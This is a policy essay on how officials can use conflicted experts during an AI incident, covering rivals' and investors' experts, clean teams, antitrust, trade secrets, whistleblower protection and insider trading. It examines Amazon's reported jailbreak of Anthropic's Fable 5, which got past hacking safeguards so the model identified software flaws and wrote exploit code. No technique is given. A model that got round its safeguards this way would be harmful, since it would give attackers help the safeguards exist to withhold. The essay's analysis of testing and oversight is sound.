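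This is another reason to ask the engineer which records X keeps. Once officials know that a log exists, X can no longer deny it, and the officials don't have to trust the engineer's judgement of what the log means.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only some of the facts, in which case the seller shows the most favourable ones. If X has 10,000 logs, of which 200 show dangerous behaviour, and officials can read 100, X could choose 100 harmless ones. A random sample of 100 would include at least one of the 200 about 87 per cent of the time, so officials should choose the sample themselves even if every log X offers is genuine.

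Milgrom and John Roberts later concluded in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that a decision-maker who reasons well and knows what the interested parties want may not need competing sources of checkable evidence. For other decision-makers, competition is generally not enough, though it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

### How well the theory fits an AI incident

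Officials can put a dollar value on the engineer's shares, but not on her friendships or her hopes of returning to X. If she left after a dispute, they may not even know whether she is biased for or against X. They should find out as much as they can about her ties, but be wary of using what they learn to calculate an exact correction to her advice.

An official who has never dealt with X may also take "low" to mean harmless, when this engineer could mean anything up to 0.9. The coin-jar experiment by Cain and his colleagues suggests that people don't discount biased advice enough even when they know about the bias. A small agency in a hurry might do better to write down how much weight it will give her reassurance before hearing it.

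Officials can use logs to confirm that the model stole passwords on Tuesday, but not that it will never do so again, so relying on any assurance about the future still takes some trust. They also need to know that X hasn't altered the logs, because Milgrom's result applies only if the evidence is genuine.

The model's least realistic assumption is that the expert knows the truth. In the first days of an incident, nobody may know how severe the failure is. If the engineer puts the severity between 0.2 and 0.8, she may be evasive or unsure. She may also be sincerely wrong because she helped build the system, and a smaller conflict of interest, b, would not correct that.

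Officials also need to know things besides how severe a fault is, and the engineer may have no reason to mislead them about those. Wolitzky explains a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, who considered a seller with two products and a buyer who wants at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so the buyer can't believe any general praise. But the seller can credibly say which product is better, and in their example this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, the engineer may want every fault to look minor but not care which of two looks worse. Officials could ask her to rank the faults and start with the one she puts first. Wolitzky warns that this honesty may be fragile, because even a slight preference between the answers could determine what the adviser says. If one of the two faults is in a monitor she designed, officials should ask someone else to rank them.

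An adviser with no ties to X can be less useful than an insider. If an outside evaluator has no stake in the result but can't see the logs, and her estimates are typically off by 0.2, they would remove about half the uncertainty. An insider who knows the truth and has a b of 0.05 would remove 81 per cent. Complete and genuine logs could in principle remove nearly all the uncertainty about what has already happened, whoever hands them over. Officials would probably gain more on the Friday night by securing the logs and a full list of X's records than by spending the same hours looking for an expert with no ties, though they would still need somebody outside X who could read what they secured.

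## Using a rival's or investor's experts to judge a failing model

Engineers at a rival developer could read the logs that officials obtain from X. They train similar models and owe X no loyalty, but they have their own conflict of interest.

Suppose officials decide that the engineer's shares make her too risky and instead call a specialist at Y, another frontier developer. Y would probably win some of X's customers after a harsh finding. Y would also like to know how X trains its models, which the investigation might reveal to its specialist. But if Y's models have the same fault, a harsh finding could lead officials to investigate Y next, which gives the specialist a reason to play down the fault.

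A rival's expert could be biased in either direction. If she found that company X's monitor was badly designed and that a training method both companies used made models deceptive, she would have a reason to exaggerate the monitor's faults and excuse the training method. Asking her to rank the two problems would work badly, although it might get an honest answer from an insider who wanted both to look minor.

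US ethics law might also prevent the government from using a rival's or investor's expert. If she joined the government while on leave from her company, section 208 would bar her from any matter that directly and predictably affected that company.

An investor's experts have the opposite incentive, because their employer loses money if X does. Some companies are both investors and rivals. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by June 2026 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Amazon also hosts Anthropic's models in its cloud and trains its own models. In June 2026, a warning from Amazon led the US government to restrict two Anthropic models.

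### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so only vetted organisations could use it. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards against hacking. Within two days, Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of these safeguards (a jailbreak) and had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws.

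On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. Accounts differ on why. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Jassy mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Cai and Haslett's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was answering a government request for feedback. Herrera and Nolan also reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, while the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) said Amazon went to the Commerce Department instead. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

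Senior officials met on the morning of 12 June. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". At about 1 pm, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. At 5.21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using the models without a government licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had shut off both models for everyone.

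Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior specialists to Washington that weekend, including the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and its head of safeguards, Dave Orr. Before the order arrived, Anthropic had also asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, to assess Amazon's report.

Anthropic's first changes to the safeguards did not satisfy CAISI or the NSA, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), so the company made more. On 26 June the government let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic also promised to cooperate more closely.

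### Three accounts of the order

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had reported the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. An unnamed source gave a third explanation, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026).

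Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share details. But people familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. If so, he was not singling out Anthropic, though most of the other models he was warning about also competed with Amazon's.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. Sacks and Anthropic may have been describing the same calls. Amodei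 argued that the problem was minor, and officials who wanted the model offline within 90 minutes could have taken that as a refusal.

It is harder to tell how far the government relied on Amazon. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models*, reported that security researchers began testing Amazon's claims after Jassy's conversations with officials. But only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and Lutnick's letter, and the government has not published its tests.

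Officials also had reasons to believe Amazon before they tested anything. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency controls before Anthropic released Fable 5, partly because Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos than the government had approved. Officials may check a rival's report less carefully when it confirms what they already think.

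### Who checked the claims

Nearly everyone who supplied technical advice had some interest in the outcome.

| Source | Contribution | Interest or tie |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers | Found the jailbreak | Their employer invests in Anthropic, hosts its models and competes with it |
| Anthropic's engineers | Tested other models and built a new safeguard | Their employer wanted its models back on sale and had just filed for a stock-market listing |
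| Katie Moussouris | Assessed Amazon's report | Anthropic chose her, and she had worked to exempt defensive security work from export controls |
| Security professionals who signed an open letter | Argued that the models were not uniquely dangerous | Many use such models at work, and some worked for Google, an investor in Anthropic and a rival |
| CAISI | Tested the old and new safeguards | Belongs to the department that imposed the controls |
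| NSA | Reviewed Amazon's findings and Anthropic's changes | Used Mythos itself and had pushed for controls |

The jailbreak almost certainly existed. Anthropic confirmed it despite having a reason to deny it, and Moussouris described the method after reading Amazon's report.

The dispute was about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used the model for ordinary defensive work, on flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. GeekWire reported that Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Journal that the information Fable produced was "still a long way from dangerous". These opinions are informed, but Moussouris was assessing a report and did not repeat the tests. After Anthropic withdrew the models, independent researchers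 could not repeat the tests without special access.

More than 100 security professionals eventually signed the open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models*. But Moussouris noted that the colleagues who signed it with her had not read Amazon's report. They could say from experience that other models also find software flaws, but they could not judge whether Amazon had found something worse.

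In one of Amazon's examples, Fable had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the same task to eight other models, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that all eight succeeded. This is fairly strong evidence that the example itself gave attackers little new help. Outsiders could repeat the test on the models that were still available, but the government has not said whether it did.

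Anthropic also said that its new safeguard blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Axios' source confirmed that agency heads approved the changes, but said CAISI had earlier found the company's fixes inadequate. Anthropic, however, said CAISI had praised both the old and new safeguards. Both accounts could be true, since a safeguard can be strong overall and still miss one technique. CAISI has not published the results that would settle the matter.

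Nobody outside the government has been able to check the suspicion about a China-linked group. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, wrote that it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House did not raise the subject when they discussed the jailbreak.

Anthropic's choice of Moussouris also made her assessment easier for officials to dismiss. She said the company was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). But an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The source suggested that Anthropic's decision to consult her might have helped bring about the export controls. Yet she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, so Lutnick's officials could have asked her to read Amazon's report as the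 government's expert before he signed the order.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Moussouris had also served on the Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government's attempt to use industry experts without letting them judge their competitors. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, much as another agency investigates plane crashes. Its members were senior officials and private specialists, including staff from Google, Verizon and the security company Palo Alto Networks. They served part-time, kept their usual jobs and could not compel companies to give evidence.

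The board reviewed a 2023 attack in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US Commerce Secretary's. The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, recused herself because Google sells competing email and cloud services. Her replacement for the review, Dmitri Alperovitch, had also worked for a Microsoft rival. He ran a policy institute, but had earlier co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software.

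Rivals also helped the board as witnesses. The board asked Google, Amazon and Oracle how they protected similar keys and compared their practices with Microsoft's, but only its remaining members drew the conclusions. In 2024, the board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and needed to overhaul its security culture. It also found that Microsoft had no evidence for its published explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. Microsoft corrected the explanation in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

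Critics thought recusal was not enough, and at a Senate hearing in January 2024 cybersecurity specialists called for a more independent board and clearer rules on conflicts of interest. Members with industry jobs could still learn about competitors' weaknesses or hesitate to criticise practices their own employers shared. But a board without such members would have known less about how large cloud systems work. Its harsh and specific report on Microsoft is some evidence that part-time industry members can do useful work. It does not show how they would have treated a fault common to all their employers.

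In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. As a result, the government had no standing panel of this kind in June 2026 to assess Amazon's report. A full review by the board would probably have been too slow, since its Microsoft review took about seven months, but officials could have called on members whose conflicts they had already examined.

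### Separating a rival's expert from her employer

Companies planning to merge already let a small "clean team" study each other's confidential material. The companies must keep competing until the merger goes through, so their sales staff may not exchange prices or product plans. The team often consists of outside consultants and employees who do not set prices or design products, and it passes on only conclusions that lawyers have cleared.

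In an AI incident, the government could put Y's specialist on a clean team. She would work on government computers, report only to officials, and have no contact with Y about the case. Afterwards she would not work on competing products for an agreed period, perhaps six months. Y would probably want compensation for losing her, and she might want a guarantee that her career would not suffer.

This would protect X's secrets better than it would protect the finding from bias. She would still know that Y gains if X loses customers, and she might own shares in Y. She also cannot forget what she has learned. A merger team can use consultants, but an AI investigation needs someone who builds frontier models, and Y will want her to return to that work. If X had found a cheaper way to train models, even a hint that the method worked could save Y months of research.

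Officials should therefore limit what she sees. Government staff could run X's model and show her its answers without giving her the weights, training data or source code. That may be enough to judge whether a safeguard works, but it may not reveal the cause of a failure, as the team without the weights found in the experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues. When a diagnosis requires internal details, an academic or a government specialist is a safer choice than a competitor.

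A rival can be more useful for finding faults than for judging them. Y has a strong incentive to search X's model for weaknesses, and if it sends officials the exact steps it used, someone else can repeat them. Amazon supplied this kind of result. Officials did not need to trust Amazon's view on the separate decision of whether the result justified withdrawing two models worldwide.

### Checking a rival's findings

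Consulting two rivals instead of one mainly helps guard against mistakes and against a rival excusing flaws it shares with X. If Y uses the same faulty training method as X but a third developer, Z, does not, Z has less reason to excuse it. But Y and Z would both gain if X lost customers, so both could be biased even if they agree that X's model is dangerous. Officials would also have to hear from X to get experts with opposed interests, whom economic theory generally favours.

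The rivals must also have tested the model separately. Suppose each company's warning has a 20 per cent chance of being a false alarm. If two companies' mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4 per cent, but if the second company only repeats the first's result, the chance is still 20 per cent. In June 2026 Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround, but Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Officials should have asked each company that contacted them what it had tested itself, and it is not publicly known whether they did.

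If Y reports that X's model will help with a dangerous task, officials can give Y's model the same task. They would learn whether withdrawing X's model would make the public safer or just send attackers to Y. The comparison also makes it harder for Y to hide a flaw that its own model shares. Officials could tell companies in advance that anyone who reports a competitor's weakness must submit its own models to the same test. That rule might discourage some companies from reporting, so the government should still accept warnings from those that refuse the test.

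However, an easy test can make a dangerous model look ordinary, because weaker models can pass it too. The eight models that matched Fable's result showed that weaker systems could handle Amazon's example, but not how Fable would perform on harder tasks with the same jailbreak. Only harder tests can confirm Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

Suppose the model without safeguards can solve 40 of 50 difficult hacking problems, while the best rival model solves five. Officials could try the jailbreak on the safeguarded model. If the jailbroken model solved 38, the jailbreak would have unlocked the abilities the safeguards were meant to block. If it solved six, it would be about as useful to an attacker as the rival model. CAISI could run this test without showing any company another's weights, and the result would depend much less on which company had raised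 the alarm.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Severity would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Such a scale would have given officials a better starting point in June. But the companies would be writing the standard for judging their own products, and all of them would benefit if it rated common weaknesses as minor. CAISI or outside researchers should at least set the threshold at which a model has to come offline.

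### Antitrust limits on cooperation

Competition law also restricts how rivals may help. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can violate it by fixing prices, and sometimes by exchanging commercially sensitive information that makes it easier to stop competing.

A company that reports a rival to the government is usually protected from antitrust liability. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads did not violate the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt truckers, even if that was their aim. Amazon's warning would therefore probably have been lawful under the act even if it had wanted to damage Anthropic. The protection does not cover sham petitions, and knowingly lying to federal officials is a separate crime.

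Direct cooperation among developers is riskier. If engineers from X, Y and Z met to identify a fault, they could probably defend sharing the technical details as a way to make their products safer. If the companies also agreed to delay their next models, customers could argue that they had agreed to limit competition. An official's presence at the meeting would not by itself make such an agreement legal.

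Chatbot subscribers made a similar argument on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Public statements alone may not be enough to support the claim, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Although the suit concerns the pace of development rather than help with a government investigation, it may make company lawyers more cautious when officials ask for help at short notice.

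Developers disagree about whether they need new legal protection. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems sufficient for exchanging technical facts about a fault. Developers would have more need of legal protection if they agreed to hold back their models, but such an agreement would also reduce competition more.

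Existing law offers companies some protection from antitrust challenges, though some of it is slow. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed collaboration, and during the Covid-19 pandemic the department promised answers within seven days. A favourable answer would not stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act to set up an agreement on medical supplies in 2020, but it took effect in August, five months after the president declared a national emergency.

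In the first days of an incident, officials can avoid most of the problem by questioning each company separately. Y and Z would send their test results to CAISI, and CAISI would tell X only what X needed to fix the fault. The companies would not have to meet or learn one another's plans, and neither Y nor Z could adjust its answer to match the other's.

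## Confidential and market-sensitive information

An investigation of X's model would produce information that X, its competitors and investors would all want early. X could use it to prepare its answers, a competitor could copy X's methods, and a trader could sell X's shares before the public heard the news. US law covers all these leaks to some extent, but it protects X's trade secrets better than the government's plans.

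### Leaks back to the developer

Officials have to tell X a good deal, because its engineers can't repair a fault they don't know about. But officials should withhold some information, such as which tests they will run next and what X's employees have told them in confidence. If X knew the next ten test questions, it could train the model to answer those ten correctly without removing the fault.

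A similar problem arose in American audit regulation, where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a sample of big accounting firms' audits and keeps its selection secret until shortly before each inspection. Between 2015 and 2017, people who worked at the board or had just left it told KPMG which of its audits would be inspected, and KPMG staff went back over the paperwork for some of them. One of the leakers was hoping for a job at KPMG. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The engineer in version A would not need to leak anything while in government, because she would return to X knowing how CAISI tests models.

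A federal ethics rule, 5 CFR 2635.703, forbids officials to trade on non-public information or to let anyone use it improperly for private gain. The rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Use of nonpublic information*, covers advice and deliberate leaks, and applies to anything an official learns through federal employment and should know is not public. An agency can discipline or dismiss someone who breaks the rule, but it applies only to current employees, so it would no longer cover the engineer once she returned to X. Criminal law protects classified information even after an employee leaves, but if officials classified their test plans, nobody without a clearance could help carry them out.

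### Trade secrets in government hands

To find the fault, the team may need to see X's source code and training methods. Under 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal official commits a crime by disclosing a company's trade secrets, processes or operations without legal authority, if she learned of them through her work. An offender can go to prison for up to a year and must lose her job. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* listed only two prosecutions under this law in fiscal 2026, as of August. This may be because officials rarely leak such secrets, or because prosecutors rarely pursue those who do. X could not sue under section 1905, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that it gives companies no right to sue. X could still use ordinary trade-secret law to sue whoever took its secrets.

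Section 1905 may not cover everyone on the team. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant was a government officer or employee, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual *Protection Of Government Property*, so the law probably does not cover a contractor's staff. The U.S. Code (2015) also covers company employees who "is or was" assigned to an agency under one federal exchange programme, so they can still break the law after returning to their company. For ordinary officials, it mentions only people who hold office, so a prosecutor might struggle to convict an expert who disclosed information after leaving the government. Officials could address both gaps by having everyone sign a confidentiality agreement that continues after the work ends.

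Too much caution would also be harmful. If X marks every document as a trade secret, officials may hesitate to warn hospitals that use the model. But section 1905 forbids only disclosures that the law doesn't authorise, and a useful warning rarely needs to include a secret. For example, officials can tell hospitals to cut off the model's access to passwords without explaining how X trained it.

### Former employees who can't speak freely

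Alumni have the opposite problem, because a confidentiality agreement with their old company may discourage them from telling the government what they know. The engineer in version B probably signed one when she joined X. If she explains to CAISI how the monitor works, X could sue her, and even a weak lawsuit would be expensive to fight. She might answer vaguely to protect herself, and officials might conclude that she didn't know the answer.

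In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures. An SEC rule already bars companies from stopping people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency, but a report that a model is dangerous may have nothing to do with securities law.

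Since 2016, federal law has also protected people who give a trade secret to a government official in confidence, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer may know of a serious danger without suspecting that X broke any law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to her situation because it forbids frontier developers to punish or silence employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk (roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage). But it covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and she has left X. European law does protect former employees who report breaches of the EU's AI Act.

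In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report serious dangers even if nobody had broken a law. But whistleblower laws are mainly for people who report a problem, and the engineer would be answering officials' questions for weeks. The simplest solution is a written release from X that names the investigation and lets her discuss anything relevant to it. If X refused, a subpoena would usually override her confidentiality agreement. CAISI can't issue subpoenas, so it would need help from an agency that can.

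### Which companies a finding could affect

Insider-trading law applies to material non-public information, meaning unpublished facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh both its probability and its likely effect, as the Supreme Court explained in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Suppose the team sees a 30 per cent chance that X will have to withdraw its model and expects a withdrawal to cut X's share price by 20 per cent. The expected fall is 6 per cent, which many investors would want to know about. So the team may hold material information well before it reaches a conclusion.

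The same finding could matter to other companies. The table uses invented figures, in which X is worth $500 billion and a 20 per cent fall would therefore cost its shareholders $100 billion.

| Company | Tie to X | Likely effect | Is the finding material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Built the model | Loses 20 per cent of its value | Yes |
| Investor worth $2 trillion | Owns 15 per cent of X | Loses $15 billion, or 0.75 per cent of its value | Probably not on its own |
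| Cloud host worth $80 billion | Gets 40 per cent of its revenue from X | Could lose much of that revenue | Probably |
| Chip supplier worth $4 trillion | Makes 3 per cent of its sales to X | Small, unless other developers also buy fewer chips | Only if the fault is widespread |
| Rival Y | Competes with X | Gains customers, or turns out to have the same fault | Possibly, in either direction |

A technical detail could therefore change which shares the team must avoid. Finding a mistake in one of X's settings should have little effect on the chip supplier, but tracing the fault to a training method that every developer uses could affect the whole industry.

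Trading in a related company can also be illegal. Matthew Panuwat learned that Pfizer would buy his employer, a drug company, and bought options on a similar drug company. In 2024 a California jury found him liable for insider trading, and he appealed. For officials, the ethics rule is stricter than securities law because it doesn't require the information to be material. In one of the rule's examples, a Navy employee who learns that a small company will win a contract may not buy shares in the company or its suppliers.

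### Insider-trading law for officials

The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026) explains that trading shares on secret information is illegal only if the trader breaches a duty. Under the classical theory, a company's insiders owe that duty to its shareholders. This would cover the engineer in version A, who is still X's employee. Under the misappropriation theory, an outsider breaks the law by using information in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it. A government analyst who traded on the finding would owe no duty to X's shareholders but would be deceiving the government, which trusted the analyst to keep it secret.

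The STOCK Act of 2012 removed doubts about whether insider trading law applied to officials by stating that they owe a duty of trust to the government and the public. It also requires senior officials to report most share trades within 45 days. The act would cover the engineer if she became a special government employee. As a contractor, she could still be liable under the misappropriation theory, most clearly if she had signed a confidentiality agreement.

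If the engineer sold her $2 million of shares before a 20 per cent fall, she would avoid a loss of $400,000. The SEC could make her repay that and seek a penalty of up to three times the amount, $1.2 million. Prosecutors could also charge her with a crime. The Justice Department advised that Tech Force members on leave from their companies could generally keep stock and options awarded earlier, and it cited recusal and insider-trading law as safeguards. If the engineer worked on X's case, she would not be recused from it, so insider-trading law would be the only one of those two safeguards left.

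Prosecutors have had more trouble with fraud laws that protect property. David Blaszczak, a former official at the US agency that runs Medicare, became a consultant to hedge funds and passed them the agency's unpublished plans to change what it paid for some treatments. In 2018 a jury acquitted him and his co-defendants of ordinary securities fraud but convicted them under other laws, including the wire-fraud statute, which applies only if the fraud takes money or property. A federal appeals court in New York upheld the convictions in 2019. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider after ruling in another case that officials who misused their power over traffic lanes had not taken property. In 2022 the appeals court reversed itself, holding that the Medicare agency's plans were part of regulating and not its property.

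That reasoning would probably cover a secret government plan to make X withdraw its model, so an official who leaked the date might escape a wire-fraud conviction in New York. X's training methods are different, because they belong to a company and are worth money to it. The same reasoning undermined the case over the KPMG leaks, and prosecutors later dropped the charges against two people whom a jury had convicted. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether the Blaszczak ruling also limits the main securities-fraud rule. Congress could remove the uncertainty by making it a crime to trade on an agency's unpublished decisions or leak them for gain, whether or not they count as property.

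### The Federal Reserve trading affair

Officials can damage an institution by trading even if nobody proves they used secret information. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Robert Kaplan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, had made multiple share trades worth more than $1 million each in 2020, while the Fed was rescuing financial markets during the pandemic. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, had traded in property investment trusts while warning publicly about commercial property. Both left within weeks, though Rosengren cited his health. Richard Clarida, the Fed's vice-chairman, resigned in January 2022 after questions about his purchase of a stock fund on 27 February 2020, the day before the Fed signalled it might act to support the economy.

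The Fed's inspector general did not find that any of the three had broken the law, but concluded that Kaplan's and Rosengren's trades made it look as if they had acted on confidential information. That appearance led the Fed to rewrite its rules. Since 2022, senior officials have been barred from buying individual companies' shares. They must give 45 days' notice before buying or selling permitted investments and hold them for at least a year, and they may not trade when markets are under unusual stress.

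A ban like this is easier to enforce than insider-trading law because nobody has to establish what an official knew or why she traded. Even so, Adriana Kugler, a Fed governor who resigned in August 2025, had reported trades in individual shares, which the rules prohibited. The 45-day notice period works for officials who serve for years, but an AI emergency might end before a surge expert was allowed to sell.

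### Betting on official decisions

An official can now profit from secret information without owning shares, by trading on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket. People there buy contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on X withdrawing its model this month cost 10 cents, the engineer could buy 50,000 contracts for $5,000 and collect $50,000 after the withdrawal. She might also be able to cause the withdrawal. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the risk that a trader has secret information from the risk that she can influence the event, and the engineer would present both.

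A prediction-market bet could also give her a new conflict of interest, even after she had sold all her shares. According to a USDA staff memo, *Restrictions on Employee Trades in Prediction Markets* (2026), section 208 bars an employee from working on a matter that would directly affect the outcome of a contract she has bought. The $15,000 exemption for listed shares would probably not apply, because it covers only securities.

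Federal prosecutors brought the first insider-trading case over a prediction market in April 2026. They accused Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, of winning more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation he had helped plan. The charges include violating the "Eddie Murphy rule", named after the star of a film about traders who try to profit from a stolen crop report. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) explains that the rule forbids federal employees to trade futures, options or swaps on information from their jobs, and forbids anyone to misappropriate such information. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 7 December, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026).

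His lawyers argued that he was gambling, and that his contracts were not swaps because Maduro's removal had no direct economic effect. Fisher (2026) reported in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* that the judge, Margaret Garnett, appeared sceptical and raised Venezuela's oil wealth. That defence would be weaker for a bet on X's model, since withdrawing a commercial product has an obvious economic effect. The lawyers also argued that the wire-fraud charge had no victim. The Congressional Research Service had noted that the Blaszczak ruling might be an obstacle to wire-fraud cases over bets on agency decisions.

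Gabriel Perez, a White House teleprompter operator, used advance copies of President Trump's speeches to bet on which words the president would say. In August he agreed to give up $107,539 in profits, pay a $65,000 penalty and stop trading for three years (Renshaw, 2026). Kalshi's surveillance team had reported the bets to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets (NOTUS, *Trump's Former Teleprompter Operator Must Pay Fine After Gambling Scandal*, 2026). Company staff can misuse secrets in the same way. According to the USDA memo, prosecutors in May accused a Google software engineer of making about $1.2 million by betting on confidential company information.

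Agencies have responded with their own rules. USDA forbids its staff to bet on anything connected with their work. The ban also covers spouses, minor children and other relatives in the household. An October directive from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reminded troops not to bet on non-public information. He warned that enemies watch these markets for signals and that "financial stakes can warp judgment", according to ABC News' *New Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic info to bet* (2026). Attackers could watch the markets in the same way during an AI emergency. If the price of a contract on X's withdrawal jumped on Saturday night, they might guess that they had only a few days left to use the model.

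Congress has done less. Davidson reports that the Senate voted unanimously to ban itself from these markets. *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, the first bill on prediction markets to clear either chamber. The bill would prohibit contracts on war, assassination and death, but not on the withdrawal of an AI model. Other bills would stop officials from betting on government decisions, and CREW's *Executive branch employees must be banned from prediction markets* argues for a ban across the executive branch.

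### From the finding to the announcement

Suppose X is publicly traded and officials call the engineer on a Friday, day 1. She can't sell her shares over the weekend, so she joins as a contractor or with a waiver. On day 2 the team concludes that X must withdraw its model, and the government announces this on day 5, before the stock market opens.

| Day | Who may know | Who may trade | Whom officials may warn |
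|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Friday | The team and the officials directing it | Nobody who knows of the unpublished failure may trade X's shares | X, so that it preserves its logs |
| 2, Saturday | Also the officials who decide, and the X managers who must carry out the withdrawal | Exchanges are closed, but prediction markets are open and nobody who knows may bet | X, and anyone in immediate danger |
| 3, Sunday | Also cloud hosts and a few critical users, such as hospitals | As on Saturday | Those hosts and users, if they agree to keep the news secret |
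| 4, Monday | The same people | The market is open, but nobody who knows may trade X or companies that the news would clearly affect | Anyone else who needs time to switch systems safely |
| 5, Tuesday | Everyone, once the government announces it | The public at once, the team later | Everyone |

Officials should not protect the market by withholding a warning from someone in danger. If attackers are already using the fault against hospitals on Saturday, the hospitals need to know that day, even if the news may then leak.

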